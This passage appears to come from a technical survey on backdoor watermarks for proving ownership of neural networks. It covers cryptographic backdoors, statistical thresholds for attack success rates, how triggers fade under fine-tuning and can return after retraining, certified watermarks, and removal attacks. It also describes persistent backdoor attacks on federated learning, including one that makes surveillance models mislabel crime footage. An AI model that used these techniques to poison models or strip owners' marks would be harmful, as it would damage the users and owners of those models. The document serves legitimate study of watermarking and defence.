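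Proofs for language models are still slow to produce. *zkComposer* (2026) reports measurements of the existing system zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores. Proving 64 tokens of output took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as generating them. A hundred trigger responses of that length would take about four hours if the prover handled them one by one. An owner could accept that delay for a rare dispute. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs that stay the same size and take the same time to check however large the model is, including for a version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

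But that system is for a provider who wants to show customers that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. In an ownership dispute, the claimant knows the triggers but the suspect may be the only one with the weights, in which case neither can generate the proof alone. So zero-knowledge verification is most practical when the suspect has published the model or a court has ordered them to hand it over.

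### Backdoors built from cryptography

In the schemes described so far, cryptography protects the record of a trigger set, but the network learns the backdoor itself and may later forget it. Two recent designs build the cryptography into the model.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) attaches a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The owner signs each trigger image, and an auditor submits the image with its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier and returns the label assigned to that image. Otherwise, the system returns the classifier's own answer. In a test with 100 handwritten digits as triggers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the system returned the assigned label for 100% of triggers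 with valid signatures and 14% without them. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't change, because the method doesn't require retraining the classifier.

Someone who has seen old triggers and signatures still can't sign a new image, so the owner can make fresh triggers for each dispute. Fine-tuning the classifier doesn't erase the backdoor, because the checker doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. The proof of persistence covers any change to those weights, as long as the checker stays in place.

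That condition is a large one, because the thief they have in mind may have stolen the model with malware or through an insider. Such a thief has the files and can probably delete the checker, which is a separate component. The authors acknowledge that the guarantees hold only against people who can query the model but not inspect it, and that the mark does not survive if a thief trains a new model on the old one's answers. The scheme gives the strongest proof when the model runs on a server the thief doesn't control, where the mark is hardest to remove but an owner rarely needs the proof.

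In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) hide the secret in the weights. Their networks begin with a fixed layer that compresses the input by multiplying it by a random matrix. Because of the compression, some different inputs must produce almost the same result, but finding such a pair is as hard as the mathematical problems behind modern encryption. The trainer can choose a secret vector z and generate the matrix so that adding z to any input barely changes the model's output. To prove ownership, the trainer reveals z, and the verifier checks that the model's outputs on z and on an all-zero input are unusually close.

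This scheme needs two queries instead of a hundred, and the model doesn't have to learn anything. When m is much smaller than n, even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power can barely distinguish a marked model from an unmarked one. If the matrix was generated honestly, a cheat can't find a z of their own for it, so innocent developers are protected from false claims. Once z is public, anyone can present it, but Bogdanov and colleagues say a zero-knowledge proof would make it reusable. They expect the proof to need little computation because it would cover only two runs of the model.

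The theorem applies only to networks with this first layer, whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range and whose later layers neither greatly magnify nor shrink differences. It also covers the model only as the trainer released it. Fine-tuning the later layers should leave the two outputs close together as long as those layers keep that property. But a thief with the weights can also change the first layer, and a little random noise there would probably separate the two outputs.

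## Measuring the attack success rate and setting a threshold

A score on a trigger set means little until the judge knows what an unmarked model would score. For n triggers x₁, …, xₙ with assigned answers y₁, …, yₙ, the attack success rate of a model f is

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the model gives the assigned answer and 0 if it doesn't. An unmarked model's expected ASR is the null rate. The judge picks a threshold γ and accepts the claim if the ASR is γ or higher.

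This statistical test makes a false acceptance when an unmarked model reaches the threshold γ, and a false rejection when a marked model falls short of it. Raising γ makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. A scheme therefore can't be judged only by how rarely it misses a marked model. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a comparison of watermarking schemes, that a test accepting every model would be perfectly robust. They also require unmarked models to score low, a property they call integrity.

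### Chance matches with random labels

Suppose the claimant draws each label at random from k classes, independently of the other labels and of the suspect model. Whatever an unmarked model answers for a picture, the label has a 1 in k chance of agreeing with it. The randomness comes from the labels, so this holds even for a model that calls every strange picture a bird. The number of matches M then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of m or more matches is

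P(M ≥ m) = Σ C(n, d) (1/k)ᵈ (1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = m, …, n

Here C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose which d triggers match. The other two factors give the chance that those d match and the rest don't. Yang and colleagues set their threshold with this sum, and *DAWN* (2019) does too. The DAWN scheme gives wrong answers to a few of each customer's queries, so that a model trained on the answers carries a mark.

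With 10 triggers and 10 classes, the probability of getting exactly five matches by chance is 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.00149. The probability of six or more is about 0.00015, so the probability of five or more is 0.0016, or about 1 in 600.

That may be enough for testing one suspect, but it is too weak for searching many models. A developer who tried the same ten triggers on 10,000 unrelated public models would expect about 16 of them to pass. A dishonest claimant could also register many trigger sets early and later present only the one that matches. With 1,000 sets, the chance that at least one passes on a given model is about 80%.

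A larger set solves both problems. For 100 triggers, the Chernoff bound gives a quick upper limit on the binomial sum. If p is the null rate and q the share of matches required (with q above p), then

P(M ≥ qn) ≤ exp(−n D), where D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.47, D is about 0.447, and the bound is e⁻⁴⁴·⁷, or about 2⁻⁶⁴·⁴. With 46 matches, the bound is only 2⁻⁶¹·⁵. So 47 is the smallest number of matches for which the bound is below 2⁻⁶⁴, and it is the threshold Tekgul and colleagues use for WAFFLE. The exact sum for 47 matches is smaller, about 2⁻⁶⁸, and by that calculation 46 matches would be enough. With a false-match probability below 2⁻⁶⁴ per set, a claimant with a billion registered sets would have less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of a false match. These figures assume 100 independent labels, but WAFFLE's labels aren't quite independent because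 its patterns repeat.

More classes make chance matches rarer, so the judge can tolerate more errors. In *DAWN*'s example of 70 triggers and 256 classes, a model can miss 80% of the triggers, matching only 14, and the chance of a false acceptance is still below 2⁻⁶⁴.

### How many triggers an owner needs

Adi and colleagues start from the acceptable risk and work back to the size of the trigger set. Let 2⁻ˢ be the highest acceptable chance of a false acceptance, and ε the share of triggers a model may miss. In this notation, their printed condition is

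n > s ln 2 / (1/k + ε − 1)

This can't be right. With ten classes and ε = 0.05, the denominator is −0.85, so every trigger set meets the condition, including an empty one.

The correct version follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite. It limits how far an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes can stray from its expected value: the chance of exceeding it by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). An unmarked model is expected to match 1/k of the triggers and has to match 1 − ε to pass, so t = 1 − ε − 1/k. Setting exp(−2nt²) to at most 2⁻ˢ and taking logarithms gives

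n ≥ s ln 2 / (2 (1 − ε − 1/k)²)

provided that 1 − ε is greater than 1/k. The printed condition lacks the square and the factor of 2. For s = 64, ten classes and ε = 0.05, the corrected bound asks for 31 triggers.

Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use, but it overestimates the number of triggers needed because it doesn't account for how small 1/k is. The exact binomial sum shows that 22 triggers are enough in that example. At a threshold of 47%, Hoeffding's inequality gives 163 triggers, though 100 are enough. The misprint doesn't affect the experiments by Adi and colleagues, who used 100.

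The choice of ε matters more in practice. Because Verify sets ε to the error rate on ordinary images, a classifier with 93.8% accuracy must match 94 triggers out of 100. A stolen copy that still matched 60 after fine-tuning would fail, even though an unmarked model would have less than a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching that many. The strict threshold gives the owner almost no extra protection against false acceptances, and it lets a thief defeat verification by damaging the mark slightly.

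### When the null rate is not 1/k

With a single target label, nothing about the labels is random, and the 1/k argument no longer applies. Suppose the hospital stamps its red square on a random sample of its own photographs and assigns them all to "bird". Some of them already show birds. An unmarked classifier that ignores the small square will label most of those "bird", and the ASR counts each one as a success. If q is now the share of birds in the sample, the null rate is

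p₀ = q a + (1 − q) b

where a is the share of stamped birds that an unmarked model labels "bird", and b is the share of other stamped pictures that it mistakes for birds.

If a = 0.9, b = 0.02 and birds make up a tenth of the sample, p₀ is about 0.11. Most of this comes from the classifier correctly recognising birds, although the rate is close to that of random guessing among ten classes. If 80% of the hospital's photographs are birds, p₀ rises to 0.72, and a model trained without the red square would usually pass at a threshold of 0.7. The null rate will be even higher if the joint model has already been trained on those photographs, because it will recognise nearly all the birds.

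Tests of federated learning often use data skewed in this way. In one split that Yang and colleagues tried, each client held at most two classes, so a client that chose one of its own classes as the target could easily have a null rate near one half. Their noise triggers avoid this problem. Qin and colleagues, however, stamp a random subset of each client's data without excluding pictures that already belong to the target class. Their split was less skewed, and the ASR still fell to about 10% in rounds when the server left out the tester's update, so the flaw probably did little harm in those experiments.

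Leaving target-class pictures out of the trigger set, or at least out of the score, fixes this and lowers the null rate to b, which is often below 1/k. But b can exceed 1/k if the classes are easily confused, as when stamped cats are labeled "dog", or if the stamp resembles something in the target class. The claimant should therefore also measure the null rate by running the same triggers through models that other people trained independently. A client in a federation can also use the joint model it received just before adding its trigger signal as a baseline. Testing that model takes one extra pass over the trigger set and would also reveal a signal left over from an earlier turn.

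Labels can also vary without being random. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates noise-like triggers by repeatedly hashing a secret key, and takes the labels from the owner's digital signature. Once the signature is fixed, the number of labels an unmarked model matches by chance depends on how it happens to label noise. Suppose it labels 60% of noise images "frog" and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. If 15 of the 100 labels in the signature are "frog", the model would match about 13 labels on average, compared with the 10 that the 1/k formula predicts.

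Choi and colleagues therefore estimate the threshold from the suspect model's outputs. They feed it random inputs and count how often the model predicts each class. A simple count would assign zero probability to any class that never appeared, making a chance match look impossible when it may only be rare. For each such class, they keep feeding in random inputs until it appears. The method matters most when the acceptable risk is tiny, because the rare classes then have the most influence on the threshold.

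Lukas and colleagues used measurement alone to set thresholds for a false-acceptance rate of 5%, scoring 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked models for the larger ImageNet collection. This method needs no assumption about labels, but a sample of 30 can't show that false acceptances are much rarer than 5%. Even if none of 30 unmarked models passes, the true rate could be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). Nobody can train enough models to confirm a rate like 2⁻⁶⁴ directly, so such a figure always depends on a formula that assumes the labels are independent.

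A sensible compromise is to measure the null rate and use the highest value observed as p in the binomial formula. For Yang and colleagues' scheme, that value is 11%, which they call the false-positive rate, although an unmarked model's chance of passing the test is far smaller. Raising p from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the Chernoff bound for 47 matches out of 100 from about 2⁻⁶⁴ to 2⁻⁵⁹, which is nearly fifty times higher but still negligible. When the trigger set is large, a small error in the null rate matters little, but an error like the hospital's 80% birds invalidates the test.

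### Sampling error and repeated tests

A marked model can fail by bad luck. Suppose the hospital's red square works on 80% of all the photographs it could be stamped on, the hospital tests 50 of them, and the threshold is 0.7, the value Qin and colleagues use. The standard error of the measured ASR is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

so readings between 0.69 and 0.91 would be unremarkable. The hospital rejects the round if 34 or fewer of the 50 match. The binomial distribution puts the chance of that at 3.1%.

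One such error in a single test is tolerable, but over 100 rounds an honest server would face about three false accusations, with a 96% chance of at least one. The table shows how this depends on the threshold for 50 triggers, a null rate of 0.1 and a true ASR of 0.8.

| Threshold | Matches needed | Unmarked model passes | Marked model fails | At least one failure in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
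| 0.3 | 15 | 7 in 100,000 | Practically never | Practically never |
| 0.5 | 25 | 1 in 10¹² | 5 in 10 million | 0.005% |
| 0.7 | 35 | 5 in 10²⁴ | 3.1% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 4 in 10³¹ | 42% | Almost certain |

A threshold of 0.5 is much better than 0.7 here for telling marked models from unmarked ones. Raising it to 0.7 reduces the already negligible risk of accepting an unmarked model as marked, but marked models then routinely fail the test, causing false alarms. The argument for a higher threshold is that a server might weaken an update without leaving it out entirely, and the client may want to detect that too.

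Using more triggers also makes false rejections less likely. With 200 triggers and a threshold of 0.7, the chance of a false rejection falls to about 3 in 10,000 per test, and the chance of at least one in 100 tests falls to about 3%. Qin and colleagues made each trigger set from a tenth of the client's data. If ten clients split the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 equally, each would have 500 triggers, and sampling error would hardly matter.

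The figures for 100 tests assume that the tests are independent. Rerunning the same triggers through the same model normally gives the same answers, so it adds no information after a failed test. In a federation the model changes every round, but a client that reuses its triggers also reuses any unusually hard ones, so its failures will tend to cluster. A client with many hard triggers may accuse the server repeatedly.

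The true ASR also varies between rounds, because what the other clients send in each round can weaken the signal. The binomial formula accounts only for sampling error, so it gives a minimum for the false-rejection rate. A federation would do better to measure that rate in trial runs with a server known to be honest.

### Readings over several rounds

In federated learning, an ASR needs to be reported with which model was tested and when. The hospital's own model may score 100% just after training on the red squares, while the combined model usually scores lower. An inclusion test uses only the combined model's score when the hospital receives it. In WAFFLE, testing the combined model before the server retrains it on the trigger set would measure something different from testing it afterwards.

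The result also depends on which triggers the tester uses. Triggers from training show whether the model still has those particular pictures memorised, while fresh photographs with the same stamp show whether it has learned the pattern. A model that had only memorised its examples could do well on the first test and poorly on the second. A set of abstract pictures allows only the first kind of test. The null rate has to come from the same kind of test as the success rate.

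A single measurement may come from an unusual round, so some studies average over several. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoor attacks on federated models, lets the attacker take part for 50 rounds, reports the mean ASR over rounds 51 to 60, and then tracks the ASR to round 2,000. A ten-round mean reduces noise but can hide rapid decay. If the ASR fell steadily from 100% to 50% over those ten rounds, the reported mean would be 75%. The mean would also be useless for an inclusion test, which concerns one particular round.

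Other studies report how long a backdoor lasts. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measures this lifespan from the first round without the attacker, using a threshold of 50% accuracy on the triggers. The paper's text defines the lifespan as the first round in which accuracy drops below 50%, but its formula gives the last round in which accuracy is above 50%. For a steady decline, the two differ by at most a round or so. If the ASR goes 60%, 45%, 55%, 40%, however, the first drop comes in round 2 and the last reading above 50% in round 3. On a noisy curve, the gap could be hundreds of rounds. The choice of threshold also affects the measured lifespan, since the ordinary attack used for comparison fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached 0% after 24.

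In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) show how much such measures can differ. They attacked a federated surveillance model so that it would label dark footage of crimes as normal, and tracked the share of such videos it misclassified. They report the number of rounds until this share falls and stays below each of five levels, from 50% down to 20%. They also count all the rounds the share spends above a level, and use its standard deviation over ten rounds to measure how long it takes to stop fluctuating.

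For intermittent attacks under federated averaging, the attack success rate took 120 rounds on average to fall and stay below 25%, but it also spent 336 rounds above 25%. Both can't be true of the same curve if "stay" means until the end of the run. The 120 probably comes from a smoothed curve or a short window, and the rate kept rising above 25% in individual rounds long afterwards. The 120 would mislead someone who needed the backdoor gone, because the trigger might still work in each of those later rounds.

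### Below the threshold or back to the null rate

A claim that training erased a signal needs a score close to the null rate, not just one below the threshold. Qin and colleagues treat erasure by clean training as confirmed because a cleanly trained model never scored above 0.7 on old triggers. But a model that matched 30 of 50 triggers would score 0.6 and fail the test, even though an unmarked model with a null rate of 0.1 would have less than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of matching that many.

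The same distinction applies to ownership marks. When Tekgul and colleagues embedded marks only before federated training, the average final scores were between 14% and 31%, all below the 47% threshold. With 100 independent triggers and a null rate of 10%, an unmarked model would match at least 14 triggers about one time in eight, but would match at least 31 less than once in ten million times. A score of 14% is therefore consistent with a lost mark, while 31% suggests a weak mark that a larger trigger set might still detect.

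A model can have an attack success rate well above zero even after its backdoor is gone. Kaur and colleagues describe some backdoors as levelling off while still active. But even a model that nobody had attacked would mistake some dark footage of crimes for normal scenes, and their tables don't give the rate for such a model. If it were 20%, a backdoor that levelled off at 20% would have disappeared completely.

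Showing that a backdoor has been erased also takes more triggers than showing that it is present. Suppose the null rate is 10% and a model gives the intended label for 5 of 50 triggers, as expected without a backdoor. The 95% confidence interval for its true ASR runs from about 3% to 22%, so the trigger might still work at twice the null rate. If the model gives the intended label for 100 of 1,000 fresh triggers, the interval narrows to between 8% and 12%. A set of 100 abstract pictures is too small for this test, but a stamp can be added to 1,000 new images.

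## What fine-tuning does to a trigger in an image classifier

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken a trigger, even when the person doing it isn't trying to remove it. The damage depends mainly on how far the training moves the model's weights. This distance varies greatly between published tests, which is one reason their results conflict on whether triggers last.

### How a backdoor fades

To embed a trigger set T, the owner looks for weights θ that keep two losses low at once:

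L(θ, D) + α L(θ, T)

Here D is the ordinary training data, L measures how badly the model's answers fit the labels, and α sets how much the triggers count. Someone who later fine-tunes the model on new data D′ minimises only L(θ, D′). If a training step happens to make the red square work less well, nothing in the new data corrects the change. Ngo and colleagues treat this as catastrophic forgetting, with the trigger set as the old task and the new data as the new task.

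Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ. For small movements, the loss on the triggers changes by about

g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the slope of the trigger loss at the starting weights and H is its curvature. After a successful embedding the slope is close to zero, so small movements do little harm. The second term grows with the square of the distance, and grows fastest in directions where the trigger loss curves steeply. The ASR hides the early damage, because a trigger counts as a success as long as the assigned label still scores highest. A mark can therefore stay at 100% for a while and then drop quickly.

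Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights of ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. The table gives the distance on CIFAR-10, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. An epoch is one pass over the data, and the learning rate controls the size of each training step.

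| Learning rate | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.85 | 5.48 | 8.45 |
| 0.001 | 19.93 | 31.34 | 45.73 |

Learning rates are comparable only between experiments that use the same training algorithm. Bansal and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. Adi and colleagues used plain gradient descent, where the steps shrink when the model already fits the data. A rate of 0.001 is therefore fairly high for Bansal and colleagues' experiments but low for Adi and colleagues'.

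Fine-tuning does less damage to the trigger when it changes only the output layer, because the earlier layers that detect the trigger stay intact. It also does less damage when the new data resembles the old data, because the model makes few errors on the new data and its weights change little.

### Early evidence that marks last

Adi and colleagues tried four kinds of fine-tuning. They trained either the output layer alone or all the layers, starting the output layer from either its existing weights or random ones. Marks embedded from the start of training kept roughly the same ASR under all four, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Marks added to a finished model survived no better in any test and sometimes worse. On CIFAR-100, their ASR fell sharply when the output layer was reset and all the layers were trained.

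When Adi and colleagues marked a model from the start, they added two trigger images to every batch of 100 photographs, so over 60 epochs the model was trained on each trigger about 600 times and each photograph 60 times. Repetition can't fully explain why these triggers lasted, because a second trigger set, added to a model that was already marked, was trained for just as many epochs and still faded. The ASR of the first set even rose. Adi and colleagues suggest that a model trained on both kinds of image from the start represents the triggers in much the same way as its ordinary data.

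They also moved marked models to new tasks. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

| Original data → new data | Accuracy on the new task | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → ImageNet | 66.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 81.9% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 24% |

The ASR is lowest where the new task differs most from the old one, although the experiments also differ in other ways. Even an ASR of 24% is strong evidence, because a label chosen at random from ImageNet's thousand classes would match about 0.1% of the time. However, a 24% ASR would still fail the strict Verify rule.

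A new task usually has new classes, so Adi and colleagues saved the original output layer and put it back for the test. A judge needs the suspect's weights to do this. The judge should also attach the same layer to an unmarked network of the same design, since the layer was trained on the triggers and might favour their assigned labels.

In 2018 these results suggested that fine-tuning could not remove a well-embedded mark, and the premise of a strong backdoor rested on them.

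### Later tests with larger steps

Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, object that researchers had tested many supposedly durable marks only at small learning rates. Adi and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned at the last rate used in training, which was 0.001 by their schedule. Gan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rate of 0.01 easily erased such marks.

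They also examined models whose weights were close to those of a marked model. Fine-tuning moved the weights by 14% of the length of the whole weight vector, which reduced the attack success rate to a low value and kept ordinary accuracy high. Moving the weights only 3% in the direction that weakened the mark most brought the attack success rate close to zero. Models without the mark therefore lie very near the marked one, and fine-tuning can easily reach one.

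Bansal and colleagues got similar results with text stamped on photographs. They gave the thief as much labelled data as the owner had. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary mark disappeared in under ten epochs, and after 50 epochs its attack success rate was 17% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 14% at 0.001. On handwritten digits the rate was still 45% to 50%, so how long a mark lasts depends on the task as well as the procedure.

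Ngo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of embedding methods. They set aside 200 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs for making triggers, then used 70% of the rest to train and mark the models and the other 30% for fine-tuning. They used ResNet-18 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

They used four types of trigger: noisy photographs, photographs with text on them, adversarially altered photographs, and pictures of house numbers, which are unrelated to the task. They labeled the triggers either all as "airplane" or with a mixture of labels. To embed them, they used Adi and colleagues' method, ROWBACK (which trains a changing selection of layers to spread the mark through the network), and three methods designed to resist erasure. They tested ROWBACK and one of those three methods only on ResNet-18.

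Most of the marked models started with an attack success rate (ASR) at or near 100%. Fine-tuning lasted 50 epochs with Adam, at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. ASR fell for all five methods, and none was consistently better than the others across triggers, labels and learning rates. ROWBACK usually had the largest drop in ASR. With noisy photographs, ASR fluctuated even at the lowest learning rate, though it fluctuated less on the transformer.

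Triggers that shared one label usually kept a higher attack success rate than those with several, most clearly on the transformer. Ngo and colleagues think that several labels take up more of the network's capacity and leave fewer examples of each. But a higher null rate may explain part of the gap, if fine-tuning leaves a model likely to classify odd images as airplanes.

Several tests from 2026 are milder than this. *X-Mark* (2026) reports that 100 epochs of fine-tuning hardly affected a mark for medical images, but the test trained only the fully connected layers at the end of the network and froze the convolutional layers. *StealthMark* (2026), which marks models that outline structures in medical images, reports that ASR fell slightly after five epochs on up to a quarter of the original training data. In a more demanding test in *ArmSSL* (2026), the attacker trained every layer of a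 marked image encoder until it converged, and a statistical test still detected the mark at the 5% level. The attacker used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, so the result is little evidence about larger steps.

### Bringing a faded trigger back

After fine-tuning had weakened the marks, Ngo and colleagues trained the models for another 30 epochs on the original training photographs, without any triggers. In many cases the triggers began to work again, and with noisy photographs the ASR sometimes returned to 100%.

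| Trigger | What retraining on the original photographs did |
|---|---|
| House numbers | Clearest recovery; on ResNet-18 at all three fine-tuning rates, though it fluctuated after the two higher ones |
| Noisy photographs | Up to 100% after the lowest rate; no clear trend after higher ones, especially on the transformer |
| Adversarially altered photographs | Recovery after the lowest rate and sometimes the middle one |
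| Photographs with text | Little recovery, and in some cases a further loss |

Their explanation relies on the loss basin, a region around a minimum from which gradient descent leads back to that minimum. The original training found weights that fitted both the photographs and the triggers. If fine-tuning leaves the weights inside that basin, training on the photographs alone leads back towards the same minimum, where the triggers also work. The rise that Adi and colleagues saw in their first trigger set could have the same cause, although they didn't investigate it.

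To check, Ngo and colleagues plotted the path of the weights across a map of the trigger loss. When retraining began, the paths turned sharply, and most headed towards lower trigger loss. This evidence is only suggestive, because the maps show two dimensions out of millions, cover only the lowest fine-tuning rate, and are less accurate for the earlier parts of each path.

The basin explanation fits the weaker recovery at higher learning rates, because those rates may carry the weights out of the basin, but it needs an extra assumption for text triggers. Ngo and colleagues suggest that photographs with trigger text share most of their features with ordinary photographs, so more training on dogs also teaches the model to recognise the dog behind the text. House numbers share few features with the training photographs, so fine-tuning would disturb their backdoor less.

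Retraining had no effect on copies made through queries. A thief who trains a new network on the outputs of the owner's model ends up with different weights, and there is no reason for retraining on the owner's data to move those weights to the same loss minimum as the owner's model.

Ngo and colleagues also tried adding original photographs during fine-tuning, as a company might ask a licensed customer to do. Adding one batch of originals after every two batches of new data helped on ResNet-18 with noisy photographs and house numbers. It didn't help on the transformer, which sometimes lost its mark faster than without the originals.

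### Could a judge use the recovery as evidence?

Ngo and colleagues propose that an owner, or an impartial party, retrain a suspect model and see whether the trigger returns. They argue that the attack success rate improves only if the model once carried the mark. Whoever runs the test would need the model's weights, or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. A strong recovery could support a claim against a suspect even if the ordinary test did not detect the mark in their model.

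The judge's most important safeguard would be to give several unmarked models exactly the same retraining. If their ASR also rises, the recovery shows only that the claimant's data teaches the assigned answers. A dishonest claimant could cause this by hiding triggers, or very similar images, among the "original" photographs. The judge should therefore require a registered commitment to the training data as well as to the trigger set, and inspect the data for triggers.

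Retraining an innocent model on the claimant's data may also make it behave more like the claimant's model, and so become more vulnerable to the same adversarial trigger images. Control models would reveal this effect only if they were similar enough to the suspect model.

The judge also has to set the length of the retraining and the threshold in advance, because an attack success rate that swings between low and high values over 30 epochs gives the claimant 30 chances to choose a favourable reading. If the trigger doesn't return, that is only weak evidence that the model never carried it, since text triggers often fail to return even in models that did carry them.

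### Embedding methods that resist erasure

Entangled watermark embedding (EWE) trains the network to represent trigger images and ordinary images in overlapping ways, so that damaging the mark should also reduce accuracy. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, EWE lowered accuracy from the beginning, to about 82% on ResNet-18, compared with 87.9% for an unmarked model. It didn't consistently outlast the other methods under fine-tuning, but it gained the most from mixing in original data and did best on ResNet-18 when a thief copied the model through queries.

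Gan and colleagues instead train the mark to survive changes to the weights. At each step they look for a small change δ that does the most harm to the trigger, then adjust the model so that the trigger works even after that change:

min over θ of [ L(θ, D) + α · max L(θ + δ, T) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖

Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical, so they take a single step in the direction that raises the trigger loss fastest. On CIFAR-10 they set ε to 0.02, so the training guards against changes of up to 2% of the weights' overall size, well short of the 14% change they measured in fine-tuning. The formula doesn't cover changes larger than 2%, so experiments have to establish whether the trigger survives them.

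The method failed at first because of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using the average and spread of the current batch. These statistics came from trigger images during embedding, but a thief fine-tunes on ordinary images. Gan and colleagues fixed this by using the statistics for ordinary images in both cases. They report better resistance to a range of removal methods. In a later comparison by Ngo and colleagues, the mark kept a good ASR on the transformer at the lowest learning rate, but like the others it lost ASR overall.

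### What a certificate guarantees

Bansal and colleagues offer a proof that no small change to the weights can remove their mark. They train the trigger set into many noisy copies of the weights, so that it also works for weights close to the originals. To test a model, the judge adds random noise to all its weights, measures the ASR, repeats this 10,000 times and takes the median.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between the noisy copies of a model and those of a slightly altered version. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then for any change Δ smaller than ε

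median ASR at θ + Δ ≥ the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile of the noisy ASRs at θ

With σ = 1 and ε = 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16. So if 84% of the original model's noisy copies have an ASR of at least 51%, every model within a distance of 1 has a median ASR of at least 51%. The judge estimates the quantile from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty.

For text triggers, the guaranteed ASR fell quickly with distance:

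| Distance moved | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |

One epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 moved the weights by 2.85 at the lower learning rate and by 19.93 at the higher one. Bansal and colleagues therefore estimate that a thief's fine-tuning would move the weights outside the certified region after 0.03 to 0.3 epochs.

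More noise during embedding extends the guarantee a little. Increasing the noise to σ = 1.2 raised the guaranteed ASR at a distance of 1.2 from 5% to 74%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 86.0% to 84.2%, compared with 89.3% for an unmarked model.

Fine-tuning moves the weights much further than 1.8, the largest distance Bansal and colleagues consider worth certifying, and still leaves a good classifier. Their reason for the limit is that moving the weights that far in the worst direction can reduce accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing. But a guarantee based on distance has to cover every model within that distance, including ruined ones, which are unlikely to match the triggers. The guarantee therefore stops holding at distances far shorter than those of the models a thief would want.

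The certificate also doesn't cover a test that only queries the model, because the judge needs access to the weights to add noise to them. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the certified mark's attack success rate without noise was 9.4% at the lower learning rate and 10.9% at the higher one, about what an unmarked model would score. With noise, the test still gave 100% in both cases.

That contrast is striking, but a judge should run the test on unmarked models before relying on it. All the text triggers had the same label, and a network with heavy noise in its weights may give one answer to almost everything. If that answer were the assigned label, the test would return 100% even if the network had no backdoor.

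Bansal and colleagues also gave thieves one hour to remove the marks, about as long as training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning all the layers reduced the ordinary ASR to 15% in 99 seconds, but the noisy test stayed at 96%. When the output layer was reset before all the layers were trained, the noisy test fell to zero in 34 seconds, but the ordinary ASR was still 56% after an hour. None of the 11 methods removed both marks, so a judge with the weights should use both tests. Removing a mark doesn't always make the model worse. The two fine-tuning methods raised accuracy by 4.0 and 1.2 percentage points, because the thief had fresh data.

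### Deliberate removal with the weights

Besides ordinary fine-tuning, a thief who has the weights can try to reconstruct an input that works like the secret trigger, then train the model to ignore it. The reconstruction doesn't have to match the original, because a network that has learned to respond to one trigger, such as a red square, will often respond to other patterns too.

*SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten published watermarks against three methods of this kind, using CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 network. Every mark began with an ASR of 100%. Nine of the ten fell to 23% or less under at least one method, and the successful attack reduced ordinary accuracy by less than three percentage points. The selection below shows how much the result depends on the method.

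| Watermark | Dehydra | MOTH | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped text | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Unrelated pictures | 5% | 54% | 7% |
| Adi and colleagues' scheme | 15% | 76% | 97% |
| Entangled embedding | 5% | 21% | 95% |
| Exponential weighting | 89% | 63% | 98% |
| SEW | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Exponential weighting was the only older scheme to keep an ASR above 60% throughout, but its changed-label marks mostly vanished when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models. A scheme can therefore withstand an elaborate removal method and still lose its marks in ordinary training.

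The SEW scheme makes the backdoor more exact. The owner trains the model to give the assigned answer for the real trigger and the correct answer for slightly distorted versions of it, which leaves fewer substitute triggers for a thief to find. Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned all the model's weights at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, and the ASR fell only at rates high enough to cause unacceptable losses of ordinary accuracy.

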